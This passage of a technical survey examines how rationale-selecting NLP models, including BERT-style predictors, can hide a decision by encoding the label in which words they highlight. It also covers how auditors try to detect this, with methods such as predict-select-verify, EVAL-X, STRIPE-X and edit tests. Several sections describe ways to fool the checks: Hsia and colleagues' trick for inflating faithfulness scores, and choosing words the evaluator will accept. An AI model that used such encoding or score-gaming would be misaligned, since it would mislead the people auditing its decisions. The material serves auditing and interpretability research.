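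They had first removed marital status and family relationship from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. If those features had stayed in, Merlin could have used them to convey a person's sex. Morgana couldn't have prevented this, because the correlation is in the data and doesn't come from Merlin's choice of features. Someone would still have to look at the rationale and decide whether judging applicants by marital status amounts to judging them by sex.

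Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could run their own Morgana on a company's hiring model. The auditor would need roughly as much computing power as the company used for Merlin, because a weak Morgana finds few errors and so makes a bad model look sound.

The training procedure gives Merlin the correct label along with the input, so Merlin selects evidence with the answer already available, which is what critics say selectors do covertly. The method allows this because it tests the evidence, not why it was chosen. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as Arthur to answer questions from retrieved documents, while Merlin supplies helpful evidence and Morgana inserts misleading passages. Arthur again learns to judge evidence without being told which of them supplied it.

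### Ordinary words chosen for a hidden reason

Another set of invented reviews shows how far each method limits a dominant selector.

| Words in the review | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| "terrible" but not "wonderful" | 90 | 10 |
| "wonderful" but not "terrible" | 10 | 90 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

Suppose that in the last row, the rest of the review determines the label, but the relevant remarks are too scattered to fit in a short rationale. The selector reads them, then selects "terrible" if the review is negative and "wonderful" if it is positive.

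REAL-X rewards this. Of the 200 reviews that contain "terrible", 140 are negative, so a predictor trained on random words outputs "negative" with probability 0.70 for that word alone, and likewise "positive" with probability 0.70 for "wonderful". The model is then right for all 100 reviews in the last row, compared with 50 if the selector always showed the same word. Showing the remarks that settled the label would score higher, but only if they are short. At $\lambda = 0.05$, raising the probability from 0.70 to 1 offsets the penalty for at most seven extra words.

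The frozen full-text classifier wouldn't prevent this either, since it presumably also classifies "terrible" as negative. The attack on the predictor lowers the predictor's confidence in both words without changing the labels. By Liu and colleagues' formula, the confidence for "terrible" would settle at 0.85.

Morgana has more effect here because "terrible" occurs in 60 of the 150 positive reviews. If Arthur accepted the word as proof of a negative review, Morgana could mislead it in 40 percent of the positive ones. Arthur would therefore have to answer "Don't know" when shown only that word, so Merlin would have to show more. Complement control also works, because the scattered remarks remain among the unselected words, where the third network can use them.

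Even training with Morgana doesn't help when the words shown are conclusive by themselves but weren't the reason for the label. For example, the selector that reads a review's closing star rating could still show the opening one, because Arthur can safely accept either. Complement control would push the selector to show both ratings, and a reader would then notice if they conflicted. In principle, a developer could combine the two methods, so that the selected words have to withstand Morgana and the unselected words have to be useless for predicting the label. But the rationale for a long review that repeats its opinions would then have to include nearly all of them, so it would no longer be short.

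All these methods also work by changing average losses over a training set. If "Iran" determined the label in only a handful of reviews, the selector could keep hiding the word, because this would barely affect the averages.

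## Deciding on the full text first and selecting evidence afterwards

The methods in the previous section try to stop the selector from misusing its influence over the label. Jacovi and Goldberg propose removing that influence. In their predict-select-verify design, the predictor reads the whole text and outputs the label before the selector chooses any evidence.

### The check and what it guarantees

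The label is $m_p(x)$, the predictor's output for the full text. A selector then proposes a mask $h$, and the same predictor reads the highlighted words alone. The highlight counts as an explanation only if

$$m_p(h \odot x) = m_p(x).$$

If the two labels differ, the selector has to propose a different highlight. Fanconi and colleagues describe adding to the highlight until the labels match, which always works eventually because the full text passes the check.

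A select-then-predict model outputs the prediction it makes from the selected evidence and never uses a prediction from the full text. Here the output is the prediction from the full text, and anyone can confirm that the evidence alone gives the same prediction by running the predictor again on just the evidence.

Three of Jacovi and Goldberg's eight claims about highlighted words treat the words as evidence: the words support the decision, the model selected them after deciding, and they are enough to reach the same decision. The design is meant to make these three claims true. It gives up the claims that treat the words as a summary, including the claim that the words contain all the information behind the decision.

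Selecting a highlight can't change a given predictor's decisions or make it less accurate, because the label never depends on the highlight. Predict-select-verify therefore avoids the kind of loss seen with FRESH, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's count made 50 percent more errors than a full-text classifier on a collection of news articles. However, the predictor also has to handle extracts, and training it to do so could make it worse at full texts.

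The check is also easy to pass for some texts. A predictor with two labels has to output one of them even for a page of blanks, so an empty highlight passes for every text that gets the same label as the blank page. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, avoid this by requiring the model's confidence to reach a threshold. If an uninformative input reaches the threshold, their method gives no explanation.

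### Whether a dominant selector is still possible

Jacovi and Goldberg write that this order makes Trojan explanations and dominant selectors "impossible", since the selector runs too late to cause the decision. They are right about the selector, but users also worried that "Iran" might determine the label of a film review while the model highlighted "disappointed", and this can still happen. The table extends the invented numbers from the opening section.

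| Text given to the predictor | Probability of "negative" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The whole review | 0.80 | Negative |
| "disappointed" alone | 0.75 | Negative |
| "Iran" alone | 0.65 | Negative |
| The review without "disappointed" | 0.60 | Negative |
| The review without "Iran" | 0.40 | Positive |

The highlight "disappointed" passes the check because the predictor outputs "negative" for both that word and the whole review. All three claims about evidence hold. Yet the predictor would still output "negative" if "disappointed" were removed from the review, whereas removing "Iran" would change the output to "positive". Training a selector to imitate people would still favor showing "disappointed", as before, and the check would not favor showing anything else.

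Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the highlighted text doesn't cause the decision, and would say that the design was never presented as if it did. This is a fair defence if the user knows the highlight is only one piece of supporting evidence, but somebody who asks why the review got its label will probably expect more.

Ruling out Trojans also requires that the predictor hasn't learned from the selector's highlights. If a developer trains the two networks together to pass the check, they could learn the word-counting code. The predictor would use the code only when the rest of the page is blank, and every highlight would pass. Jacovi and Goldberg avoid this by training the predictor on random highlights.

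Zheng and colleagues object to deciding first and want the model to gather evidence before it predicts. Deciding first does have a drawback in a dispute, because the operator can answer any complaint about the highlighted passage by saying that something else in the file mattered. But gathering evidence first is better only if the selector does it impartially, and they themselves argue that nobody can tell whether it does.

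### Asking why this label and not another

Many highlights can pass the check, and some are barely informative. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of the word "nice" in a long product review. To find more useful highlights, they draw on research into how people explain things. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank something, but not why he chose water over tea. An explanation accounts for why one thing happened rather than an alternative, which philosophers call the foil.

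In their contrastive method, the user picks a foil, meaning a label that the model didn't output, and highlights some words $h$ that seem to support it. If the predictor doesn't output the foil for those words, the user has learned that it disagrees about what they are evidence for. If it does output the foil, a search finds the smallest larger highlight that brings back the original label:

$$h_c = \arg\min_{h' \supset h} |h'| \quad \text{such that} \quad m_p(h' \odot x) = m_p(x).$$

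The words in $h_c$ that aren't in $h$ answer the user's question, because they were enough to switch the predictor from the foil to the label it gave.

Jacovi and Goldberg apply this to a news story about a flaw in Siemens phones that might hurt the company's earnings. The correct topic was business, but the model predicted science and technology. The predictor got the topic right when it was given the story without its headline. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" made it wrong again. A developer would learn from this that the headline caused the error, which highlighting some technology words would not have shown.

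In this example a program chose $h$ by looking for the longest highlight that produced the foil. The same procedure would expose "Iran". Assuming that blanking no other single word changes the label, the longest highlight for which the predictor outputs "positive" is the review without "Iran", so "Iran" is the only word left to add. Jacovi and Goldberg think the manual version is more useful, but it could easily miss this. If a user highlighted "Interesting", the search might return "disappointed", since it could return either word if adding either one would change the label.

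An exhaustive search is slow for anything longer than a sentence. The thirteen-word review has 8,192 possible highlights, which a computer can check quickly. In a 140-word review, just trying every way to blank up to three words takes about 457,000 runs of the predictor, and that search would still miss a cue that the reviewer repeats four times.

### Whether the predictor can read a page of blanks

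Zheng and colleagues also object that text with most of its words blanked out is unlike anything a classifier normally reads, so the classifier's output could be arbitrary. If it is, the check compares a real decision with an arbitrary one. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's own idea to criticize such tests, arguing from how people understand explanations that the altered texts should resemble the training data.

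Jacovi and Goldberg had partly anticipated this. They use BERT, a language model originally trained to fill in masked words, and add randomly highlighted texts when they train it to classify. The original training alone wouldn't be enough. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that such models usually train with 12 or 15 percent of words masked, while a short highlight may leave 90 percent masked. They also expect a model to forget how to handle masks while it learns to classify complete texts.

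Their experiments support this. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, in the ordinary way, then gave it texts in which every word was masked. Apart from its length, such a text gives no clue to its label, so the best guess is the most common label. The model did worse than it would have by always guessing that label.

They then tried a simple change to the training, leaving half the texts in each batch complete and masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in each of the others. Unlike the random masks in REAL-X, these produce many short extracts, since about one in ten of the masked texts keeps a tenth of its words or less.

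The retrained models handled fully masked text properly, and on complete texts they were as accurate as ordinary models on average over 16 datasets. So predict-select-verify seems to lose little or no accuracy with this kind of model. Training took up to about twice as long, and on two artificial reasoning tasks the larger model failed to learn in up to three of five runs.

Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test that compares the network's activations for a masked text with those for held-out texts masked at random. Only the models with the new training passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that a text is normal, because the test can only detect that a text is unusual. Still, Zheng and colleagues' objection is much weaker for models trained this way.

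Even when the predictor has been trained on masked text, its output for "disappointed" alone reflects what reviews containing that word are generally like, as in REAL-X. That output may have little to do with how the predictor used the word in a particular review.

### When several highlights pass

Carter and colleagues address the problem of multiple highlights by listing several sufficient input subsets. Their method needs only a model's outputs. It repeatedly blanks the word whose removal lowers the model's confidence least, until no words are left. Then it restores words in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. The restored words form one sufficient subset. The method blanks those words and repeats the search on the rest of the text, stopping when the model's confidence on what remains falls below the threshold.

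One long beer review contained three subsets with no words in common, each of which was enough for the network to predict a good rating for smell. Such a decision has no single correct highlight. A user who saw only one of the three would see real evidence but get a misleading idea of how much the decision depended on it.

Blanking the whole collection always changes the decision, but that doesn't justify Carter and colleagues' conclusion that the words responsible for the decision must lie somewhere in the collection. If the threshold for the film review is 0.70 and "disappointed" is the last word the search blanks, restoring it gives a confidence of 0.75, so it forms a subset by itself. The rest of the review gives only 0.60, so the search stops. "Iran" isn't in the collection, although blanking that one word would lower the confidence to 0.40. The contrastive search finds "Iran" and this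 one doesn't, because a word can be too weak to support a decision alone and still change the decision when blanked.

The check at least rejects many explanations that merely sound right. When Carter and colleagues gave their network only the sentences that people had marked as describing a beer's smell, these often weren't enough to preserve the decision. A subset that was sufficient for one network also usually wasn't sufficient for a network of a different type, even though the two performed about equally well on the beer reviews.

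Sufficient subsets can also make no sense to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the method to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The networks were at least 99 percent confident on subsets that averaged less than 5 percent of the pixels, in which people could see nothing meaningful. One network classified its own 5 percent subsets with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a separately trained copy reached only 25.8 percent on them.

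A highlight like this passes verification but, like a highlight of commas, gives the reader almost no information. Jacovi and Goldberg regard similar findings on text as successful debugging, because they reveal that a model accepts strange evidence. That seems right for a developer, but such findings are less useful to someone who wants to dispute a decision.

The 2020 study also claims that these scattered pixels are real statistical patterns in the photographs, because new classifiers trained only on such subsets were nearly as accurate as classifiers trained on whole images. But the method chose pixels that supported the category the original network had predicted after processing the whole image. The choice of pixels could therefore encode that category, and the new classifiers could have learned the code. Classifiers trained on random pixels were much less accurate, as either explanation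 would predict.

### Requiring the label to survive other changes

Blanking is only one way to test whether the unselected words matter. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three standards. A highlight has baseline sufficiency if the label survives when a fixed filler, such as a blank, replaces everything else. It has probabilistic sufficiency if the label usually survives random replacements. Robust sufficiency requires the label to survive every replacement within some permitted range. If $B(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of $x$, this means that

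$$m_p(x') = m_p(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x) \text{ with } h \odot x' = h \odot x.$$

Predict-select-verify checks only the baseline standard. Under the robust standard, the highlight "disappointed" fails if the permitted versions include one with "Hawaii" in place of "Iran", because that edit changes the label without changing the highlight. The highlight must include any word that can change the label by itself. The robust standard is also stronger than the guarantee for select-then-predict models, which covers edits to unselected words only if the selector's mask stays the same.

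For some networks, a computer can prove robust sufficiency. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a tiny network whose three inputs are 0, 1 and 1. The network gives one class a score of 15 and another a score of 46, so it predicts the second. If the last two inputs are held at 1 while the first takes any value from 0 to 1, tracing the lowest and highest possible values through the network shows that the lower score stays between 15 and 22 and the higher between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so the last two inputs are provably sufficient.

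The usual way to find a small sufficient set is to start with all the inputs and try removing each in turn, keeping any input without which the rest can't be proved sufficient. Each attempt requires a proof about the whole network, and the time this takes can grow very quickly with the network's size. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds this up by merging units that behave alike, which gives a smaller network whose output ranges always contain the original's outputs. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the resulting explanation is too large, the method gradually restores the merged units.

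The procedure stops when it can't remove anything more from the set, but trying removals in a different order may produce a different set. Requiring the smallest set wouldn't guarantee a unique answer, since several could tie, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that even getting close to the smallest size is computationally intractable in general. Faithfulness by construction needs no search, whereas the procedure's proofs come from a separate analysis after training, which is why *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) classes such explanations as post-hoc.

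The permitted range is harder to choose for text than for images. In an image, it can cover slight changes in the brightness of each pixel, but a slight change to the numbers that represent a word may not correspond to any word. If the range allows any word to replace any other, almost every word has to be in the highlight, because changing "short" to "magnificent" could change the label. A useful proof for the film review would need a list of reasonable substitutions, such as one country for another, and whoever wrote the list would already have to suspect which words affect the label.

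### Training a network to highlight its own evidence

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the computationally intensive search by training one network to output both a label and a highlight. During training, the network processes each text twice, the second time with the unselected words replaced, and the loss function penalizes changed labels and long highlights. This does not prove that a highlight is sufficient, so they measured how often the label stayed the same after the replacement.

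| Task and replacement | Share of words highlighted | Label unchanged | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, masks | 29% | 98.1% | 0.89 |
| Film reviews, random words | 50% | 95.7% | 0.87 |
| Sentence pairs, masks | 39% | 95.9% | 0.32 |
| Sentence pairs, random words | 54% | 95.4% | 0.61 |

On film reviews with masks, the sufficient-input-subset method was almost as reliable, at 97.9 percent, and needed only 23 percent of the words, but it took about 15 seconds per review instead of a thousandth of a second. On the sentence-pair task, which is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its reliability was only 49 percent. Where masks are the filler, the lack of a proof matters little for an individual text, because a user can rerun the network on the highlight and discard the highlight if the label changes.

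The greater worry is that the network could learn a code, signaling the label through which words it selects. This is joint training again, because the same layers produce the label and the highlight, and training rewards the network whenever it can recover its first answer from its own selection. One result on handwritten digits looks suspicious. The network highlighted 0.65 percent of each image, or about five pixels, which would rarely be enough for a person to tell a 4 from a 9. Yet its label stayed the same 99 percent of the time when random values replaced all the other pixels.

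A developer could check for a private code by giving the highlights to a separate predictor trained only on random extracts, as in REAL-X. If that predictor recovered the labels, the highlights would contain evidence that doesn't depend on such a code. If it didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, since Carter and colleagues found that subsets chosen without such training also often fail to transfer between models.

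## Whether sufficiency scores and other tests detect a hidden decision

Someone auditing a finished select-then-predict model usually can't retrain it, but they can test whether the predictor gets the right label from the rationale. This test reveals very little about a hidden decision. Zheng and colleagues' counting model does as well on this test as a full-text classifier, even though the words it selects are useless as evidence.

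An auditor would not expose a code by training a new predictor on the same rationales. The new predictor would also receive one word from every text labeled positive and two from every text labeled negative, so it too would learn to count the words. Jethani and colleagues make this objection to retraining on the selected inputs. In the 200 invented reviews about Iran, a new predictor would reach the same 80 percent accuracy as the old one.

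### Raising the scores without changing the explanation

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores come from running one classifier on the full text, the rationale and the remaining words, so they don't require a new predictor. Hsia and colleagues found a way to raise both scores while barely changing the classifier's labels and highlights on ordinary texts.

They train a second network to recognize whether an input is a full text, a rationale or a text with its rationale removed. Full texts go to the original classifier. For the other two types, the second network also predicts which label the classifier gave the full text, and the program gives that label a confidence of 1 if the input is a rationale and 0 if the rationale has been removed.

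Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. The two scores then add up to

$$\bigl(m(r)_j - m(x)_j\bigr) + \bigl(m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j\bigr) = m(r)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

which can't exceed 1. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the total for LIME's highlights rose from 0.16 to 1.00. On film reviews, comprehensiveness for highlights based on attention weights rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even random highlights benefited. On MultiRC, their comprehensiveness rose from 0.10 to 0.75, while LIME's highlights scored 0.31 without the trick.

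This was deliberate manipulation, but a network that trains on its own extracts could also learn to treat them differently from full texts. A high score is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor knows how the developers trained the classifier.

### Judging rationales with an independent predictor

Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which scores rationales by how well an evaluator performs on them. Like the predictor in REAL-X, the evaluator trains on random extracts, never on the selector's choices. It doesn't learn to associate a two-word rationale with a negative review, so the counting code doesn't help it. When Jethani and colleagues tested the digit classifier that selects a single pixel, accuracy fell from 96.0 percent with its own predictor to 11.4 percent with the evaluator.

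Puli and colleagues analyze a version based on log-probabilities. If $x_v$ stands for the words at the selected positions, the score is the average of

$$\log P(y \mid x_v).$$

The probability is based on all texts with those words in those places, including texts from which the selector would have chosen different words, but the average is taken over the rationales the selector actually produces.

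In the three-coin example, where $c$ determines whether the selector shows $a$ or $b$, the label matches the visible coin 90 percent of the time, but the evaluator gives a match a probability of only 0.7. With natural logarithms, the score is

$$0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.44.$$

A selector that always shows $c$ is not encoding, but $c$ alone gives no information about the label. The evaluator therefore outputs 0.5, and the score is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. Higher scores are better, so EVAL-X ranks the encoding rationale above the non-encoding one.

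Measuring the evaluator's accuracy instead wouldn't help here. An evaluator that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a match still predicts the value of the visible coin, and that prediction is right 90 percent of the time. The model's own predictor has the same accuracy, so an auditor looking for a drop in accuracy would find none.

### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for such scores. A score is a weak detector if no encoding explanation can reach the highest possible score. It is a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. "Explanation" here means the selector's whole rule for choosing words, not the rationale for one text.

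EVAL-X is a weak detector because a rationale gets the highest score only if the selected words predict the label as well as the full text does, for every text. The choice of words then can't add any information about the label. But showing the entire text also gets the highest score, and a short rationale often can't. If the selector may show only one coin, the encoding rule gets the best possible EVAL-X score, −0.44. Weak detection is therefore little help to an auditor comparing short rationales.

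ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", fails even the weak standard. It blanks the selected words, trains a new predictor on the remaining ones and gives the rationale a good score if that predictor does badly. As with complement control, the coin selector gets the best possible score, because it always removes the only coin that could help the new predictor.

Puli and colleagues report the same failure for a score they call FRESH and attribute to Jain and colleagues. They define FRESH as deleting the selected words and predicting from the rest, but the predictor in Jain and colleagues' pipeline receives only the selected words. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the FRESH described earlier.

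The conclusion still holds if an auditor uses FRESH, Jain and colleagues' actual procedure, as a test. A new predictor trained on the coin selector's extracts always receives the coin that matters, so it learns to output that coin's value and is right 90 percent of the time. No predictor could do better even with all three coins, so the encoding rationale again gets the best possible score. However, Jain and colleagues designed FRESH to build a classifier and didn't offer it as a test for encoding.

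### Subtracting a penalty for encoding

To get a strong detector, Puli and colleagues measure how much information the selection adds and subtract a multiple of it from the EVAL-X score. Their measure, ENCODE-METER, is

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\bigl[\,I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\,\bigr].$$

As before, $E_v$ is 1 if the selector chooses exactly the positions $v$, and 0 otherwise. The mutual information $I$ measures how much learning $E_v$ reduces uncertainty about the label when the words at those positions are already known. The formula averages this over the rationales the selector produces, and the result is zero exactly when the selector is not encoding. The combined score is

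$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\phi,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Puli and colleagues use $\alpha = 20$ in all their experiments.

For $a = 1$ in the coin example, the probability that $y = 1$ was 0.7 from the value alone, 0.9 if the selector chose $a$ and 0.5 if it chose $b$. The selector is equally likely to choose either coin. With $H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ for the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event, the information is

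$$H(0.7) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(0.9) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(0.5) \approx 0.61 - 0.16 - 0.35 = 0.10.$$

By symmetry, every other rationale gives the same value, so $\phi$ is about 0.10.

| What the selector shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X with $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| $a$ or $b$, depending on $c$ | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| $c$ and the coin it points to | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |

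Puli and colleagues prove that a non-encoding explanation can't score below what an evaluator would get with no input, which is −0.69 when two labels are equally common. A STRIPE-X score below that value therefore shows encoding, if the estimates behind it are right.

Another test of the scores used pictures divided into four patches. Two patches show animals, and the color of a third determines which animal the label depends on. The explanations were built by hand, so it was known in advance which ones were encoding.

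| Explanation | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The color and the relevant animal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same animal patch | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based code | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based code | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the relevant animal (marginal encoding) | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Higher is better in every column. ROAR gives two encoding explanations the same score as the best non-encoding one. EVAL-X ranks the best explanation first but puts two encoding explanations above the fixed patch. Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding explanations below both non-encoding explanations.

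Puli and colleagues call STRIPE-X a strong detector, which they define as a single score that correctly ranks every pair of an encoding and a non-encoding explanation. They prove only that for each such pair, some $\alpha$ is large enough to rank it correctly, and an explanation that encodes only occasionally may need a much larger $\alpha$.

For example, suppose the coin selector shows $c$ nine times out of ten and uses the encoding rule the rest of the time. A fourth input, unrelated to the label, determines which it does. EVAL-X is about −0.668, and ENCODE-METER is only about 0.0006. At $\alpha = 20$, the STRIPE-X score is −0.680, which is higher than the −0.693 for always showing $c$. To reverse this order, $\alpha$ must be about 42. A selector that makes hidden decisions for only a small share of texts could go undetected in the same way.

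A strong detector also may not rank the most useful explanation highest. Always showing $c$ doesn't help the user predict the label, yet a strong detector has to rank it above every encoding rationale, including one whose choice of words adds only a little information.

### What an auditor has to estimate

In the coin example, the rules of the game determine every probability, but for text an auditor has to estimate two sets of probabilities with trained models. Either set of estimates can be wrong.

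EVAL-X requires the probability of each label given any selection of words. On synthetic data, Jethani and colleagues found that their single evaluator gave similar results to separate models trained for each subset of inputs. Estimating these probabilities is harder for reviews, because the evaluator rarely trains on extracts as short as a typical rationale.

ENCODE-METER also needs to know how predictable the selector's choice is. Puli and colleagues rewrite it as

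$$\phi = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(E_v \mid x_v = a,\, y)\;\|\;P(E_v \mid x_v = a)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. They train a classifier to guess whether the selector would choose certain positions, given the words there. Sometimes the classifier also receives the label. If the label improves its guesses, the selector's choice contains information about the label.

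Puli and colleagues give an example in which a faulty evaluator makes noise look like a perfect explanation. The label is 1 if two coins differ and 0 if they match, and the other two inputs are random numbers. The evaluator has wrongly learned to output 1 whenever it receives only the first random number, and 0 whenever it receives only the second. A selector that reads the coins can show the evaluator the first random number when the coins differ and the second when they match. The EVAL-X score is 0, the highest possible, although neither number is related to the label.

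Multiplying ENCODE-METER by 20 also multiplies its errors. In the picture experiment, the best explanation isn't encoding, so its penalty should have been zero, but the penalty lowered its score from −0.34 to −0.38. ENCODE-METER was therefore off by only about 0.002. An error of 0.02 would have lowered the score to −0.74 and made a good explanation look like an encoding one. Such errors are more likely with text, where a selector may have thousands of masks to choose from and most may occur too rarely for a classifier to learn much about them.

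### Choosing words that the evaluator will accept

A selector that makes a hidden decision can also get a high EVAL-X score by choosing words that the evaluator associates with the selector's label. Hsia and colleagues show two ways to do this on film reviews.

In one case, a classifier labels the full review, and a program highlights the words in it that are most typical of that label. The program finds them by comparing how often each word occurs in training reviews with and without the label. It has no information about why the classifier chose the label. With 10 highlighted words, EVAL-X was 83.7 percent accurate, compared with 92.5 percent for the full-text classifier. With 100 words, it reached 92.4 percent. Hsia and colleagues treat a drop of more than 10 percent as a sign of encoding, so neither result would have been flagged. With a single word, accuracy was only 61.5 percent, which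 would have been flagged.

Their other method is to use the evaluator itself to search each review for one word that makes it output the desired label. Someone without access to the evaluator can train copies of it, because the training recipe is public and the data are the same. Hsia and colleagues used the votes of four copies to find such words. The real evaluator was 84.0 percent accurate when given only these single words, while the model being explained was 89.0 percent accurate.

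These results don't contradict the proof that EVAL-X is a weak detector. The proof concerns the highest possible average log-probability, whereas Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and a related ranking score. An evaluator can output the right label nearly every time while giving it a lower probability than the full text would justify.

The first method resembles Zheng and colleagues' disguised model, which highlights the three most positive or most negative words. Words like "terrible" are evidence of a negative review, so they deserve a good EVAL-X score. But the selector chose them only after the classifier had produced a label, and a test of whether words are good evidence can't show when or why the selector chose them.

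### Running the model on its own rationale

Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proposes a check that works on one text at a time and needs no new training. The auditor gives the rationale back to the whole model, including the selector, and compares the two labels. If $S_x$ is the text with only the selected words, the check is

$$m(S_x) = m(x).$$

Her example is a model that scores the sentiment of a review according to the first rule that applies.

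| Phrase in the review | Word selected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | "very" | 1 |
| "not good" | "not" | −0.8 |
| "good" | "good" | 0.8 |
| None of these | None | 0 |

For "The movie is very good", the model shows "very" and outputs 1. When it receives only "very", the selector finds none of the phrases it looks for and the model outputs 0. The outputs differ, so the check fails, exposing that the selector relied on "good" without showing it. The same model passes the check on "The movie is good", so Camburu recommends checking each text separately.

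She also uses a stricter version, which requires the selector to choose the same words again when it receives only its own selection. Any text that passes the stricter version also passes the simpler one, because the predictor then receives the same input both times. In Jacovi and Goldberg's predict-select-verify check, only the predictor reads the extract, whereas in her test the selector processes it too.

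Passing the check doesn't rule out a hidden decision. For example, a selector might show a comma for positive reviews and a period for negative ones. Given only a comma, it may well select the comma again, since there is nothing else to select. The selector that uses "Iran" to decide whether to show "disappointed" also passes if it selects "disappointed" when given only that word. The disguised model would probably pass too, since a full-text classifier is likely to label three negative words as negative.

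A failed check is also ambiguous, because either a hidden dependence or just the selector's unfamiliarity with blanked-out text could cause it.

### Editing the words the model did not select

A more direct test leaves the selected words alone and changes the others. For a model without randomness, there are three possible results.

| After the edit | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|
| Same mask, same label | This edit made no difference |
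| Different mask, same label | The edited word affected the selection |
| Different mask, different label | The edited word affected the label through the selection |

The design guarantees that the label cannot change while the mask stays the same. If replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" moves the highlight from "disappointed" to "interesting" and changes the label to positive, the auditor has shown that "Iran" affected the label without appearing in the rationale. This is true however good "disappointed" looks as evidence and whatever its EVAL-X score.

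The new highlight helps distinguish this case from more innocent ones. If someone replaces "movie" with "masterpiece", a sensible selector might highlight "masterpiece" and the label might become positive, so the user would see the word that caused the change. After the edit from "Iran" to "Hawaii", neither highlight includes the changed word, so the user can't tell from either why the label changed.

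Even that result doesn't prove that the selector chose a label first. Changing $c$ in the coin example can also move the highlight and change the label, although that selector can't have made a hidden decision. The edit proves that an unselected input matters, but finding out whether the selector had already chosen a label would require examining its internal computation.

An auditor can also use many edits to measure encoding in the model's own labels. For example, a language model could write 100 plausible reviews that keep "disappointed" in the same place. Suppose the selector again picks only that word in 70 of them, and the audited model labels all 70 negative but labels 25 of the other 30 positive. Then 75 percent of all the reviews are labeled negative, compared with 100 percent of those where the selector picked only "disappointed". The selection adds information about the label beyond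 what the word in that place provides, so the rationale is encoding.

Puli and colleagues describe a similar alternative for estimating ENCODE-METER, in which a generative model fills in the unselected inputs and the selector then runs on the completed texts. This avoids training a new classifier for every selector, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the generated texts.

Finding no change is much weaker evidence than finding one. Trying 50 substitutes for each of the twelve unselected words in the review about Iran takes only 600 runs but misses any effect that requires changing two words together. Trying every pair would take another 165,000 runs.

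Realistic rewrites can also miss a hidden decision. The selector from the earlier example reads a review's closing star rating but shows the opening one when the label is negative. The two ratings always agree in the data, so ENCODE-METER is zero, and a language model that imitates the data when it rewrites reviews will keep them in agreement. If an auditor changes only the closing rating from one star to five, the label becomes positive and the highlight moves to the closing rating, even though the originally highlighted opening rating hasn't changed. To find this, the auditor has to make the two ratings disagree, which they never do in the training data.

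## What experiments on trained models have found

Most of the failures described so far come from hand-built models or invented tables of reviews. A few teams have looked for the same failures in models trained in the ordinary way. Their experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and many of the networks were small even for the time, so the numbers describe those models and not current language models.

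### Predicting the label from the mask alone

If a selector encodes its answer in the positions it picks, the label should be predictable from the mask alone. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this on trained select-then-predict models. They trained another network to predict the label each model had output from its masks, without the words. The table gives that network's accuracy in percent. A dash means they couldn't get the training to work.

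| Dataset | Random guessing | 2016 joint method | 2019 joint method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AG News (four news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials, three labels) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
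| 20News (twenty discussion topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

Lei and colleagues' 2016 method trains both networks together. The 2019 method, from *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, does too, but it smooths the yes-or-no choice.

The largest gain over guessing in percentage points is on IMDB, where the masks of the 2016 method gave the label away 69.1 percent of the time. A mask that always gave it away would carry one bit about the label. If the model output both labels equally often, an accuracy of 69.1 percent means that the mask carried at least

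$$1 + 0.691 \log_2 0.691 + 0.309 \log_2 0.309 \approx 0.11 \text{ bits}.$$

So this model had probably not learned anything like Zheng and colleagues' word-counting code, which any network could decode from the mask nearly every time.

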